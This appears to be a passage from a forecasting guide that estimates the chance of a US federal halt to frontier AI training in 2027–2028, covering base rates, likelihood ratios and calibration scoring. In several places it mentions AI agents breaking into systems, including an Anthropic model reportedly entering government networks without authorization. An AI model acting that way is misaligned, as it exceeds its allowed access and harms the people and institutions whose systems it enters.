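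The 1.8 percent estimate covers only pauses that develop from restrictions on released models. If a forecaster adds 1.5 percentage points for statutes and responses to a disaster, the total is a little over 3 percent. The estimate is sensitive to the guesses behind it. Doubling the share of orders that extend to training would raise it from 1.8 to 3.5 percent.

To estimate the chance of a pause from the Metaculus question on whether the government will take control of an AI company, a forecaster needs two more figures: the chance of a pause if the government takes control and the chance if it doesn't. Both matter because a pause could happen without a takeover. If those chances were 5 and 2 percent, the panel's 20 percent chance of a takeover would imply a 0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 2 = 2.6 percent chance of a pause. That is close to the 2 percent chance without a takeover, so the panel's forecast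 adds little.

### How much weight to give the result

If a panel of a hundred active forecasters had answered the reference question itself, most people should give its figure at least as much weight as their own, unless they had a specific reason not to, such as direct knowledge of a draft order. A figure translated from a different question should get much less, perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the total weight, because every step of the translation depends on their own guesses. For a market with only $10,400 in trades, the lower end of that range is safer.

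The weighting works best on odds, as with likelihood ratios. Suppose the forecaster's own estimate is 6 percent and the translated figure is 3 percent, or odds of 0.064 and 0.031. If the translated figure gets 20 percent of the weight, the combined odds are 0.064^0.8 × 0.031^0.2 = 0.055, a probability of 5.2 percent. Equal weights would give about 4.3 percent.

Forecasters who have already accounted for a piece of news should not treat the price change it caused as a new signal. Suppose a president endorses a pause, which raises a forecaster's estimate from 2 to 29 percent, as in the earlier example, and a market on the reference question rises from 2 to 25 percent. The market's odds have risen about sixteenfold, and multiplying the forecaster's updated odds by the same factor would raise the estimate to 87 percent. That would count the endorsement twice, since the traders were reacting to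 it too. The forecaster should instead average the two estimates, which gives a figure between 25 and 29 percent.

Sites also copy one another, as Solflare copies Kalshi, and people on Manifold could look up the Metaculus forecast before betting. Similar forecasts on several sites may therefore reflect one group's opinion.

An unexplained jump in the price of Kalshi's AI-pause contract is more likely to come from one enthusiastic buyer than from someone who knows about an order before the public does. The market is small, and Kalshi's terms bar the AI companies' employees, and anyone else with important private information, from trading on the contract. A likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.2 is enough until a reason for the jump appears, and then the forecaster should replace it with a ratio for the news itself.

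## A worked estimate for the United States

The reference question asks whether a federal halt to training will begin in 2027 or 2028. As of 6 December 2026, a reasonable estimate of the probability is about 4 percent. Halving or doubling one of the inputs would put the estimate between 2 and 8 percent.

Each input below is a measurement (a count anyone can repeat), a value taken from a source, or a judgement. Judgements come with a range in brackets. Very few inputs are measurements.

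### The starting figure

Past moratoria gave a starting range of 1 to 8 percent. This range comes from a measured count of years, but also from judgements about which technologies to include and how much weight to give the 2010 drilling moratorium.

For a single figure, the calculation uses the geometric mean of that range, √(1 × 8) ≈ 2.8 percent, because the ends differ by a factor of eight. Multiplying the low end by about 2.8 gives the mean, and multiplying by the same factor again gives the high end.

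### Two futures

The chance of a pause depends heavily on whether a major AI accident happens first, so each route needs two estimates, one with an accident and one without. A major accident is one that disrupts hospitals, payments or power for days, or that causes many deaths. The earlier incident table lists judgement-based rates of 0.15 a year for the first kind and 0.01 for the second. At the combined rate of 0.16 a year, the chance of at least one major accident in two years is 1 − exp(−0.32), or 27 percent (range 15 to 45 percent).

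*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a survey of people who have worked in government, nearly half of them in the Defense Department. The 10 percent in the headline can't be used as the accident rate here, because it is for humans losing control of AI, which is far more extreme than a week without card payments.

### Four routes

An executive order is the most likely route. The incident table implies eight minor break-ins by AI agents in two years, each with a 0.08 percent chance of leading to a qualifying halt, so the chance of a halt without a major accident is 0.64 percent. Major accidents add 2 × (0.15 × 5.4 + 0.01 × 35) = 2.3 percentage points over the same two years. The chance of at least one major accident in that time is 27 percent. If one happens, the chance of a halt is 2.3 / 0.27 = 8.5 percent, or 9.1 percent with the minor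 break-ins included.

A statute is further off. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump opposed regulation. That week, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted senators as saying that none of three AI proposals was advancing: a kill switch from Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican; a ban on superintelligence from Sanders; and a safety bill from Hawley. Democrats have since won both chambers, but they would still need dozens of Republican votes to override a veto.

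Metaculus forecasters have put the chance of a US-Chinese deal to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9 percent. We can split this into 6 percent if there is no major accident and 17 percent if there is one, which keeps the weighted average at 9. Most such deals would slow training or restrict certain uses without stopping anything for 90 days.

Court orders matter least, since only a federal court counts and the suit to halt development is in California's state courts.

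| Input | No major accident | Major accident | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| President or agency imposes a qualifying halt | 0.64% (0.2 to 2) | 9.1% (3 to 20) | Judgement |
| Both chambers pass a bill that halts training | 0.6% (0.2 to 2) | 3.5% (1 to 10) | Judgement |
| The bill becomes law | 35% (20 to 60) | 50% (30 to 75) | Judgement |
| The law stops two developers in time and for 90 days | 80% (50 to 90) | 80% (50 to 90) | Judgement |
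| The US and China agree to limit AI development | 6% (3 to 10) | 17% (8 to 30) | Source for the average, judgement for the split |
| The agreement requires a halt to training | 15% (5 to 30) | 15% (5 to 30) | Judgement |
| The halt binds US developers in time and for 90 days | 25% (10 to 40) | 25% (10 to 40) | Judgement |
| A federal court imposes a qualifying halt | 0.03% (0.01 to 0.1) | 0.1% (0.03 to 0.3) | Judgement |

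Multiplying the three statute rows gives 0.17 percent without a major accident and 1.4 percent with one. The three agreement rows give 0.23 and 0.64 percent. The estimate counts each pause once, under the route that began it. For instance, a pause that the president ordered to carry out a deal with China would count as an international agreement.

| Route | No major accident (73%) | Major accident (27%) | Overall |
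|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 0.64% | 9.1% | 2.9% |
| Statute | 0.17% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| International agreement | 0.23% | 0.64% | 0.34% |
| Federal court order | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| At least one | 1.1% | 11.0% | 3.8% |

The bottom row treats the routes as independent within each future. Nearly four-fifths of the 3.8 percent comes from futures with a major accident.

The two estimates are 2.8 percent from history and 3.8 percent from the routes. The first does not depend on who is president or what the law allows, and the second is based almost entirely on judgements that could all be wrong in the same direction. I weight them equally and take the geometric mean of their odds, which gives odds of √(0.0288 × 0.0391) = 0.0336, or a probability of 3.3 percent.

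### Signals not yet used

These figures already reflect most of the year's news. Trump's hostility lowered the estimated chance that a bill becomes law. The June order against Anthropic's models informed the guesses about what officials do after a scare, and the Hugging Face attack helped set the rate of minor break-ins. Multiplying by a full likelihood ratio for any of these would count the same evidence twice. The estimate still needs adjusting for any further evidence they provide and for a few events that the routes left out.

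| Group of signals | Ratio left over | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI agents and the reactions to them | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| The midterms, polls and local votes on data centers | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| New weaknesses in encryption | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic's delayed training run and Amodei's November proposals | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

The first group is the largest. Amodei's call for a slower pace, the support from Altman and Musk, Trump's answer, the White House accord, the subpoenas and California's suit against OpenAI all followed a few months in which AI agents got out of control. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) describes another case, in which an Anthropic model entered government networks without authorization. According to AiSeek, which summarises other outlets' reporting, the administration responded on 9 October by making incident reports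 mandatory but had not specified penalties. Alarm among company heads makes a pause somewhat more likely, but pledges and reporting rules make it less likely by giving officials a milder option, and these effects roughly cancel out.

The change of control in Congress would justify a ratio of 1.2 to 1.5 by itself, but the estimate for the statute route already accounts for it. The change was also not very surprising, since a month before the vote Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress.

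The newest signal is a report by Hashim and colleagues that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fear of hacking led to the only binding order against AI models in 2026, so a new reason for that fear should raise the estimate, but only a little, because the obvious remedy is better encryption.

Anthropic's delay could persuade officials that pausing is practical or that no law is needed. Congress's anger at Nvidia over chips diverted to China gets a ratio of 1, because the dispute is about exports.

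The four ratios multiply to 1.21, which raises the odds from 0.0336 to 0.0406. The estimate is 3.9 percent.

Weighting history and routes equally hardly affects this result, since history alone would give 3.4 percent and the routes alone 4.5 percent.

### Comparison with markets and panels

No one has put the reference question to a market or panel. The nearest figure is Polymarket's price for the government removing a second Anthropic model from public use. Converting that price to a probability for the reference question, and allowing for other routes to a pause, gives a little over 3 percent. Even giving this figure a fifth of the weight would lower the 3.9 percent estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points. The closeness of the two figures is weak confirmation, because the conversion relies on several of the same judgements as the estimate.

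Forecasters rightly give weaker events much higher probabilities. In October 2025, Metaculus showed a 25 percent chance of federally mandated safety checks before 20 January 2029. Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) stood at 10 percent, among 72 forecasters, for the government having a veto over frontier AI deployment before 2028. Neither event would stop training. Both forecasts predate the interventions of 2026, so they are probably too low now. But raising them to 50 percent would still be compatible with a 4 percent chance of a pause.

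Some questions can resolve yes without making a pause more likely. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 26 percent in May 2026 and counts mandatory incident reporting as a safety requirement. If the October reporting rule came in an executive order, that market might resolve yes even though no developer had to pause any work. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* (2026) recorded 30 percent on Polymarket in the same month.

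One market forecast is hard to reconcile with the calculation. In May, traders on Manifold's *Will the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S.4214) pass Congress* put the chance that both chambers would approve a federal freeze on new data centers by 3 January 2027 at 8 percent. The route figures imply only about a 1.4 percent chance that both chambers would pass a halt to training, even with two years instead of seven months. A freeze on building might be more popular than a halt to training, but the more likely explanation is that small markets overestimate the chances of unlikely events, and this one had only eight traders.

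Traders also tend to expect dramatic events to recur. In June, soon after the order against Anthropic, Manifold users put the chance of new restrictions on another American model before 2027 at around 50 percent. By early December the government had not issued another such order.

Skilled forecasters may err in the other direction on questions about the technology. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that last summer the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous math problems, during 2026. AI solved one in November. A lower estimate for accidents from such a panel would therefore be a weak reason to lower the one used here.

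Alexander also reports that specialised AI forecasting systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Anyone could put the reference question to several of these systems in an afternoon and treat them as a panel. Their answers about a pause after an accident would be less reliable, because such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

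### If every headline counted separately

A forecaster might reach the same 3.3 percent but then treat each alarming headline as new, independent evidence. The ratios below are mostly at the top of the ranges suggested earlier, and none is above 1.5. A few of the headlines were not mentioned earlier. In September, for example, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

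| Ratio for each | Headlines | Combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Amodei's call; the Democrats' victory | 2.25 |
| 1.3 | The Hugging Face attack; Altman's support; mandatory incident reports; the subpoenas; Anthropic's delay; the encryption disclosures | 4.8 |
| 1.2 | Kennedy's kill switch; the Sanders-Casar bill; the MONITOR Act; the SAFE draft; the accord's deadlines; Polymarket's 40 percent; California's suit | 3.6 |
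| 1.1 | Musk's support; the officials' survey; the recess request; the US-Chinese incident channel; the suit to halt development | 1.6 |

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of the 20 headlines gives about 63, which raises the estimate from 3.3 to 68 percent. Multiplying them is a mistake, even though each step looks reasonable on its own, because most of the headlines stem from the same few causes, and the 3.3 percent already accounted for several of those causes.

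Adding discouraging headlines doesn't lower the estimate enough. If *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (Oliphant, 2026), Roll Call's report on the lack of consensus and Stanciuc's report on the stalled bills were each given a ratio of 0.7, the estimate would still be 42 percent, more than ten times the grouped estimate. A forecaster who reads the news every day will find far more than 23 headlines.

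### Halving and doubling the inputs

Changing one input at a time and rerunning the calculation shows which inputs are most worth estimating better. In the last three rows, the figures for both futures change together.

| Input | Answer if halved | Answer if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Combined ratio for unused signals (1.21) | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Starting figure from history (2.8%) | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Chance of a major accident (27%) | 3.1% | 5.1% |
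| Executive halt if there is a major accident (9.1%) | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Executive halt without a major accident (0.64%) | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Statute | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| International agreement | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Federal court order | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The ratio for unused signals affects the estimate most because it multiplies everything else. Halving or doubling it is a severe test, however, because the combined ratio would be 2.1 with every group at the favourable end of its range and 0.7 with every group at the unfavourable end.

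The two accident inputs look less important than they are, because half the estimate's weight is on history, which dampens the effect of any change to the routes. If one input is wrong, the other is likely to be wrong too. An AI capable of knocking out a payment system would frighten officials more than the models of 2026 did, so a forecaster who doubles the chance of an accident has some reason to double the chance that it leads to a halt. Doubling both gives an estimate of 6.8 percent.

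The statute row barely matters, which may disappoint anyone following the bills closely. Even doubling it adds less than a quarter of a point.

### A sceptic and a believer

People who use the same method can still disagree by a factor of more than 20. The sceptic in the next table thinks the government will keep choosing pledges and release controls, and serious accidents are rare. The believer expects AI to become much more dangerous in 2027 and politicians to react.

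| Input | Sceptic | Middle | Believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure from history | 1% | 2.8% | 8% |
| Major accident by the end of 2028 | 15% | 27% | 60% |
| Executive halt, with / without an accident | 3% / 0.2% | 9.1% / 0.64% | 20% / 3% |
| Statute, with / without | 0.5% / 0.05% | 1.4% / 0.17% | 6% / 1% |
| International agreement, with / without | 0.2% / 0.05% | 0.64% / 0.23% | 4% / 1% |
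| Federal court order, with / without | 0.05% / 0.01% | 0.1% / 0.03% | 0.3% / 0.1% |
| Ratio for unused signals | 0.8 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Estimate for the reference question | 0.7% | 3.9% | 19% |

The sceptic and the believer's most important disagreement is about accidents. If the sceptic adopted the believer's probabilities for a major accident and for an executive halt after one, and changed nothing else, the sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.7 percent to 2.9 percent. Adopting only the believer's starting figure would raise it to 2.1 percent, and adopting only the believer's view of the unused signals would raise it to 1.4 percent. It would therefore be more useful for them to discuss what officials would do in the week after a hospital network failed than how to read the latest speech.

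The believer's accident figure has serious defenders. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks AI will probably automate and accelerate much of AI research in 2027, and that superintelligence might arrive around early 2028 without a slowdown. Jurkovic concludes that avoiding catastrophe may require "aggressive pacing" or a pause within 6 to 12 months.

But Jurkovic advises campaigners to lobby Congress or the administration for a federal pause only if a major incident, roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack, happens within six months. Otherwise, Jurkovic favours persuading the companies to stop voluntarily or California to act. Neither would count under the reference question, so someone could expect a pause soon and still think a federal one unlikely.

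### Watch list for the first half of 2027

The percentages in the third column are judgements of how likely each event is. Each update starts from 3.9 percent, and the deadline is 30 June 2027 unless the table gives a different one.

| Event | Date or trigger | If a pause is coming / if not | New estimate if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approves SAFE with its limits on capability growth | Committee vote | 45% / 30% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
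| Committee approves the FRONTIER Act | Committee vote | 60% / 55% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Committee approves the MONITOR Act | Committee vote | 35% / 30% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| All six companies in the accord hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | 70% / 75% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Officials use an emergency power to stop a training run at any company | A binding order | 20% / 1.5% | 35% | 3.2% |
| Judge lets the suit to halt development go ahead | First ruling on dismissal, whenever it comes | 52% / 50% | 4.1% | 3.8% if dismissed |
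| The US accepts a G20 draft that limits training | A published or leaked text | 6% / 1.5% | 14% | 3.7% |
| Trump asks Congress for power to block dangerous models | A formal request | 25% / 10% | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Trump endorses a binding halt to training | A statement he doesn't retract within two weeks | 15% / 1.5% | 29% | 3.4% |

A Congress eager to regulate AI might approve all three bills, so their approvals would not be independent evidence. If more than one clears committee, forecasters should use only the largest update. Committee approval of SAFE warrants the largest update only because the bill would limit capability growth. If a committee removes those limits, approval should count no more than it would for FRONTIER. The formal introduction or reintroduction of a bill warrants no update.

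The auditor deadline comes first. Meeting it would be slight evidence that the accord is a substitute for a pause, while missing it might lead officials to issue a legal order. If that order covers training, the estimate uses the emergency-power row instead of the auditor row.

That row has one of the largest updates on the list. The estimate goes no higher than 35 percent because a second developer would still have to stop and the order would have to stay in force for 90 days.

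The suit's first ruling should change the estimate very little, whichever side wins. If there is no ruling by 30 June, the estimate should stay the same. A G20 communiqué about human control that sets no limits on training counts as a no, even if the leaders praise it.

If Trump makes both statements on the list, only the stronger one counts. The same rule applies if he endorses a halt and officials then issue an order, because the order would carry out the endorsement.

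After a major accident, the forecaster should set the table aside and use 11 percent, the figure for futures with such an accident, without averaging it with the historical figure, which comes mostly from years without one. If three months pass without an order or a draft that covers training, the forecaster should reverse most of the increase.

The most likely outcome for the first half of 2027 is that none of the strong signals appears. Multiplying together the updates for each missing signal would lower the estimate too much, because a quiet spring would explain most of the absences. The passing of six of the 24 months would by itself lower the estimate from 3.9 percent to about 2.9 percent. If there has also been no emergency order, no change in Trump's position and no committee vote on SAFE by 30 June, the estimate should be about 2.5 percent.

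## Testing calibration on an event that may never happen

One outcome can't show whether a forecaster is good. If no pause has begun by the end of 2028, someone who put the reference question at 4 percent can't claim much credit, because people who put it at 1 or 15 percent also expected no pause. If a pause does begin, 4 percent may still have been a good estimate.

The usual scoring rules show how little it reveals. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both.

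| Forecast | Brier, no pause | Brier, pause | Logarithmic, no pause | Logarithmic, pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 3.5 |
| 6% | 0.0036 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 2.8 |

If no pause comes, a forecast of 3 percent scores slightly better than one of 6 percent, but the outcome is evidence for the lower forecast by a ratio of only 0.97 / 0.94, or about 1.03 to 1. A pause would favour the 6 percent forecast by 2 to 1. Neither ratio is large enough to show which forecaster understood the situation better.

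The Brier and logarithmic rules both give forecasters the best average score for stating the probability they believe, but the logarithmic rule penalizes false certainty much more heavily. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 3 percent but says zero worsens their expected score only from 0.0291 to 0.0300. Under the logarithmic rule, the same forecast would get an infinitely bad score if a pause happened. Forecasters of rare events should keep both scores and never say zero.

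When a rare event happens, better forecasters can score worse than others. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a question from September 2011 about whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of that year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20 percent, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The tournament's scores ran from 0 to 2 and are halved here to match the Brier scores above. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 scored by untrained people working alone, although training and teamwork both improved accuracy in the tournament as a whole.

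### How many questions a fair test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives 3 percent to each of many unrelated events, when the true rate is 6 percent. A test with an 80 percent chance of catching this error, and a 5 percent chance of wrongly faulting someone whose 3 percent was correct, needs

n = [(1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.842 × √(0.06 × 0.94)) / (0.06 − 0.03)]² ≈ 257,

or about 260 questions. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. Out of 260 events, about 8 should happen if the rate is 3 percent and about 16 if it is 6 percent. The forecaster should reject 3 percent if 13 or more happen. Asking about an AI pause once every two years would take 520 years to produce that many answers.

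Probabilities closer to 50 percent are much quicker to test. It takes only about 15 questions to tell a true rate of 60 percent from one of 30 percent, which is also a doubling.

### Twenty nearer questions

A practical way to test calibration is to forecast many events that share causes with a pause but will be decided within one to six months. The set below starts on 6 December 2026. Its probabilities are judgements, rounded to one of four values to keep the scoring simple.

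| Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A congressional committee holds a hearing mainly about frontier AI | 28 February | 90% |
| Sanders or Casar reintroduces the pause bill | 31 March | 90% |
| Trump publicly rejects an AI slowdown again | 31 January | 90% |
| A California legislative committee holds a hearing on a bill to regulate AI development | 30 April | 90% |
| The companies ask the judge to dismiss the suit to halt AI development | 31 March | 90% |
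| The head of OpenAI or Anthropic testifies to Congress | 31 March | 60% |
| A congressional committee approves any bill regulating frontier developers | 31 May | 60% |
| A developer or evaluator confirms a new break-in by AI agents | 28 February | 60% |
| US and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in 2027 | 30 April | 60% |
| All six companies in the White House accord say they have minimum internal standards | 31 January | 60% |
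| The House or Senate passes a bill regulating frontier developers | 31 May | 30% |
| The Commerce Department orders a developer to restrict another model | 31 May | 30% |
| The White House publishes its framework for vetting models | 31 March | 30% |
| Officials set penalties for failing to report AI incidents | 31 March | 30% |
| The judge decides whether the suit to halt AI development can go ahead | 31 May | 30% |
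| The pause bill gains a Republican cosponsor | 31 May | 10% |
| A cabinet member says existing law lets the government halt training | 31 May | 10% |
| The Federal Trade Commission files a complaint against OpenAI or Anthropic | 31 May | 10% |
| OpenAI settles California's suit over the Hugging Face attack | 31 May | 10% |
| A developer sues a federal agency over a restriction on its models | 31 May | 10% |

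Each question needs resolution criteria as exact as those of the reference question. The spread of probabilities matters because any forecaster would score well on a set of near-certainties. If the probabilities in the table are right, about 9.5 of the 20 events should happen, and the forecaster should expect a Brier score of about 0.16.

These questions are relevant because they share causes with a pause, but for the same reason their outcomes aren't independent. One alarming incident in January could produce a hearing, a committee vote and an agency order, and a forecaster who missed the incident would get all three wrong. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, the 20 questions give only about as much information about calibration as 7 unrelated ones (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 6.9). A new set every six months would bring the total to 80 by the end of 2028 and spread the questions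 over different political conditions.

### Reading a calibration chart

A calibration chart groups forecasts by their stated probability. It plots that probability along the bottom and the share of events that happened up the side. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean events happened less often than the forecaster expected. If the points are above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, the forecasts were too extreme.

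The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were fairly well calibrated but slightly overconfident, and were worst when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100 percent made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for those made in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to forecasters not updating their forecasts.

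With five questions at each level, the chart can reveal only large errors. If someone's 90 percent forecasts are perfectly calibrated, all five events will happen 59 percent of the time, and exactly four will happen 33 percent of the time, so four out of five is no reason to change anything. After four sets there will be 20 questions at each level, and the chart will be able to reveal smaller errors.

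Good calibration isn't enough either. The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events given that probability that happened. Discrimination, or resolution, measures how far those shares differ from the overall rate, so it is higher when a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Variability depends only on the overall rate, so the forecaster can't affect it. The next table gives invented results for three people who answered the same 20 questions. Ten of the events happened, so the variability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for all three.

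| | Events that happened, by forecast | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10%: 0 of 5; 30%: 2 of 5; 60%: 3 of 5; 90%: 5 of 5 | 0.0075 | 0.13 | 0.1275 |
| Ben | 10%: 1 of 5; 30%: 2 of 5; 60%: 3 of 5; 90%: 4 of 5 | 0.0075 | 0.05 | 0.2075 |
| Carla | 50%: 10 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Ana and Ben are equally well calibrated, but Ana is much better at telling which events will happen. Carla said 50 percent every time and is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) warn that a forecaster can always make the calibration score arbitrarily small, and they recommend testing expertise with the Brier score instead.

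### What good scores would show about the main forecast

Good scores on these questions would show that the forecaster understands how Congress, the agencies and the courts behave, and doesn't mistake speeches for decisions. That skill should last. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) reports that forecasters with a record of high accuracy tend to maintain it. When Atanasov and colleagues randomly split tournament questions into halves, forecasters' accuracy on the two halves correlated at 0.75. But the typical question in that tournament lasted 81 days, so this is better evidence about forecasts of the next committee vote than about forecasts of a halt to training in 2028.

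Good scores would also leave the most important inputs untested. In the worked estimate, nearly four-fifths of the probability from the four routes came from scenarios with a major accident. A forecaster could correctly predict every hearing in a spring without one and still be wrong by a factor of three about the probability that officials would impose a pause after an AI system shut down a hospital network.

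Bad scores would be more useful. If events given a 60 percent chance happen only 30 percent of the time over several sets, the forecaster's odds were 3.5 times too high. Dividing the odds for the reference question by 3.5 would lower its probability from 3.9 percent to 1.1 percent. Errors on likely events may not carry over fully to rare ones, so a reasonable compromise is to divide the odds by the square root of 3.5, which gives 2.1 percent.

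Forecasters can also practise on unlikely events in other fields, such as a regulator grounding a type of aircraft or withdrawing a common drug, to check whether events they give a 3 percent chance happen about 3 percent of the time. Fifty such forecasts every six months would make 200 by the end of 2028, not far short of 260.

### Training, teamwork and updating

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to use reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The table gives average Brier scores, halved as before, from the second year for questions open at least a month. A forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.25.

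| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Alone, trained | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| In teams, trained | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters, in teams | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Teamwork helped more than training, probably because members shared news and challenged one another's reasons. The superforecasters led partly because the project had grouped together the best performers from the first year. Luck can't explain much of their lead, though, because they didn't slip back towards the average in the second year. The first column shows that untrained people working alone did little better than a coin toss at the start of a question, which is a reason for caution when forecasting an event two years away.

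According to Atanasov and colleagues, training improved accuracy by about 8 to 10 percent in each of four seasons. Their model predicts a score of 0.195 for an untrained person who makes 1.1 forecasts per question and 0.165 for one who makes 2.8. Frequent updaters began no more accurate than other people but finished more accurate. This doesn't prove that updating caused the improvement, since keen forecasters may also read more. People who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse, so a forecaster should have a reason for leaving an estimate unchanged.

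### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can take the same test. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, but also describes the benchmark as relatively easy. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several systems at that level. One of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

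The institute had last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it compared people and machines on different questions and adjusted for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects to this, and points out that developers now know which data sources half of the benchmark relies on. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

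Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters on identical questions. In spring 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points per question below a team of ten professionals, where zero means equal accuracy. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above, so the tournament's 99 questions didn't establish which team was better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a gap of only 0.26 points, again in the professionals' favour and too small to distinguish from chance.

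These results may not carry over to a pause. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. An AI system answering the reference question would have no market price to copy. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, now thinks they are close. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he writes that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, but that it sometimes misapplies probability or relies too much on its own reasoning. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

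AI systems are probably most useful as competitors. A forecaster can answer the 20 questions first, put them to several strong systems on the same day, and score all the answers together. If the systems beat the forecaster on two sets in a row, their answers deserve more weight. Including every available system would be a mistake, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament did about 12 points worse than the professionals.

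### A log of estimates and reasons

A forecaster needs a dated record, because people easily misremember an old estimate once they know the outcome. Each entry should give the estimate, the reason for it and the next signal the forecaster expects. Only the first entry in the sample below is real.

| Date | Estimate | Reason | Expected next signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2026 | 3.9% | Worked estimate | Companies hire outside auditors by 31 December |
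| 4 January 2027 | 3.7% | All six companies hired one | A hearing on frontier AI by 28 February |
| 1 March 2027 | 3.4% | The hearing was routine, and two of the 24 months have passed | A committee vote by 31 May |

Every three months, the forecaster should list the events that mattered and check which ones they had not anticipated in their log. Someone keeping a log in spring 2026 would probably have missed the June order against Anthropic's models, because officials had never used export controls that way. The lesson would have been to watch existing laws as well as new bills. The review should also cover expected signals that never came.

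The log can also show whether estimates are drifting towards the forecaster's hopes. The forecaster should write down on the first day whether they want a pause. At each review, they can divide the settled questions into events they wanted and events they didn't. If they gave the wanted events an average probability of 50 percent but only 30 percent happened, while their forecasts for the unwanted events were accurate, hope is the most likely explanation. A colleague who wants the opposite outcome could also rate the evidence in the log without seeing the forecaster's likelihood ratios.

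The probability of a pause by a fixed date normally falls as the date approaches without one, so a long run of small decreases is not by itself a sign of bias. The forecaster should subtract this expected decline before looking for a pattern in the remaining changes.

### The charge of false precision

A figure like 3.9 percent implies more precision than anyone has, so the forecaster should say "about 4 percent, plausibly 2 to 8" in public and keep the decimals for the arithmetic. Numbers can also persuade readers more than the evidence justifies, especially if they remember the 4 and forget the range.

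But vague words are worse, because they hide disagreement. The sceptic and the believer in the worked estimate could both say that a pause is "unlikely but possible", although one means 0.7 percent and the other 19 percent. An investor who heard only this phrase wouldn't know that one of them expected a loss 27 times as large as the other did. Nobody could score the phrase for accuracy afterwards. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, favour open competitions, which show who gives more accurate probabilities on which topics and so make public debate more transparent.

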